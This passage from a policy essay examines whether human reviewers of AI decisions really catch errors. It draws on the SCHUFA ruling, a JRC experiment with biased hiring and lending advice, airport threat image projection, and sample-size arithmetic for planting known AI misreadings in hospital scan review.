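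European data protection law comes closer to a test of what reviewers do. It restricts fully automated decisions. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender's choice decisively depends on it, even when an employee has the formal power to choose otherwise. To show that its staff really decide, a bank would need evidence of their behaviour, including what they would have decided without the score.

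### Professionals with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether oversight prevents discrimination, run at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a generic AI that discriminated, and others used one that its designers had programmed to be fair.

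The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. If they had been filtering out discrimination, they should have rejected the biased AI's advice more often.

Decisions made with the fair AI's help were less biased by gender, though the participants' own biases still affected them. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. On this evidence, an employer who can afford only one improvement would do better to fix the software than to add a reviewer.

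In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and Gaudeul and colleagues saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that some participants followed biased advice because they didn't think it was their job to correct it, which a trust questionnaire would not have revealed.

The professionals made their decisions in hypothetical scenarios, so nobody was denied a real loan. With real applicants, they might have been more careful, or a heavy workload might have made them less careful.

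### Planted errors

Airports can test security screeners during ordinary work with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a fake threat, such as a gun, to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a body that sells tests for screeners, says the technique also helps keep screeners motivated and attentive.

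The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) specifies how such a system must work. In the January 2020 version, the machine must give no hint that a fake image is coming. It must then show screeners whether they caught or missed the fake, and also show them when they reacted and there was no fake. The fake threats must appear in varying positions. Each screener logs in under a unique identifier, and the system must be able to keep individual results for at least 12 months. Where the system uses images of whole bags, it should reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same one twice in 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

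A hospital could do the same with its AI scan reader by slipping archived scans that the AI misread, and whose outcomes are known, into the day's work. If one scan in fifty were planted, a doctor who reads 60 scans a day for 240 days would see 288 planted errors in a year. If she caught 24% of them, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make only half as many errors of its own in the same year, and the hospital would never learn about many of them.

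The archived scans must look like today's, with a believable name, date and medical history, and the software has to remove them before anyone acts on them. The AI errors they contain should also resemble the ones the AI makes now. If the archive holds only obvious errors or predates the last software update, the catch rate will overstate how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

The hospital also has to score false alarms, because a bonus based only on catching planted errors would give reviewers no reason to avoid them. A reviewer who rejected a quarter of all outputs at random would catch a quarter of the planted errors, about as many as the reviewers in the calculation above, but would also overturn nearly 2,400 correct outputs for every 10,000 reviewed.

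### Cost, and people who know they are being watched

Finding out roughly how many errors reviewers catch is fairly cheap, though critics are right that behavioural tests are expensive for some purposes. Twenty doctors could each spend a morning reading 50 archived scans, five of them with a wrong AI reading. Together they would see 100 wrong readings, enough to estimate a catch rate of 24% with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

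Measuring how often doctors overturn correct readings takes a larger trial. The same session contains 900 correct readings, and if the doctors overturn 1% of them, the margin of error runs from about 0.35% to 1.65%. Across 10,000 cases, that range would leave between about 410 and 540 errors after review, so the small trial can't show whether review reduces errors. To narrow the margin to 0.2 percentage points either way, the hospital would need about 9,500 correct readings with known outcomes.

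Nobody will pay for the large trial at every hospital and for every system. A regulator could reasonably ask for it once for each kind of system and workflow, starting where a missed error can kill someone or make them lose their home, and ask each hospital only for the small trial. A hospital that can't afford even the small trial could still use the software, but it shouldn't count the reviewer as a safeguard when it assesses the risks.

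The other complaint about trials is that people behave differently when they know they are being watched. A radiologist in a trial may look twice at scans she would pass in thirty seconds on a Friday afternoon, so the trial probably overstates what review achieves. Time stamps give a simple check. If doctors spend 90 seconds on each scan in the trial but 40 in daily work, the trial doesn't show how well review works in practice.

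Planted errors reduce this problem because they arrive unannounced over several months. They don't remove it, since the hospital ought to tell staff that some errors are planted, and a doctor who expects them may stay more alert. This helps while the planting lasts, but the measured catch rate may no longer hold once it ends. Staff may also fear that a manager will use the results against them. The hospital will probably get more honest behaviour if it uses individual scores only for training and publishes only the department's figure, though it will have to decide what happens to a doctor who misses nearly everything.

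### Whether safeguards hold in use

A safeguard that worked in the approval trial can fail later if the software is updated, the patients change, or the hospital cuts the time for each scan. A department can detect this quickly with planted errors. If one scan in fifty contained a planted error, twenty doctors would face about 1,440 of them in three months. The margin of error would be near 2 points, enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 24% to 18%. Random audits of real cases are also needed, because planted errors test the reviewers and don't show whether the AI itself has got worse.

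The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and to write a monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment dropped the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That template would be a good place to ask for catch rates and audit results, which makers can get only with their customers' help.

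A short monthly trust questionnaire costs little to run, and a sudden drop in scores would be a good reason to examine the latest update. But it is a poor way to detect a rise in errors, because reviewers can lower their trust only in response to errors they notice. Scores will therefore be steadiest in departments that catch almost none. Suppose a doctor reads 60 scans a day and catches 24% of the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, it makes three errors a day and she notices one on most days. If an update raises the error rate to 8%, it makes nearly five, and she notices about one more every two days. The harm has risen by 60%, but she may attribute the difference to a bad week.

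Complaints and appeals have a similar weakness. Few people appeal against a decision when they don't know that software made it, so a fall in appeals may mean that the safeguards work or that fewer people have heard of them. An agency can find out which by asking a random sample of the people it turned down whether they knew about the software, whether they tried to reach a person, and what happened. It should also reopen some of these cases to see how many refusals were wrong. If most of the people wrongly refused never appealed, the right of appeal isn't protecting them, even if those who did appeal say they trust the agency.
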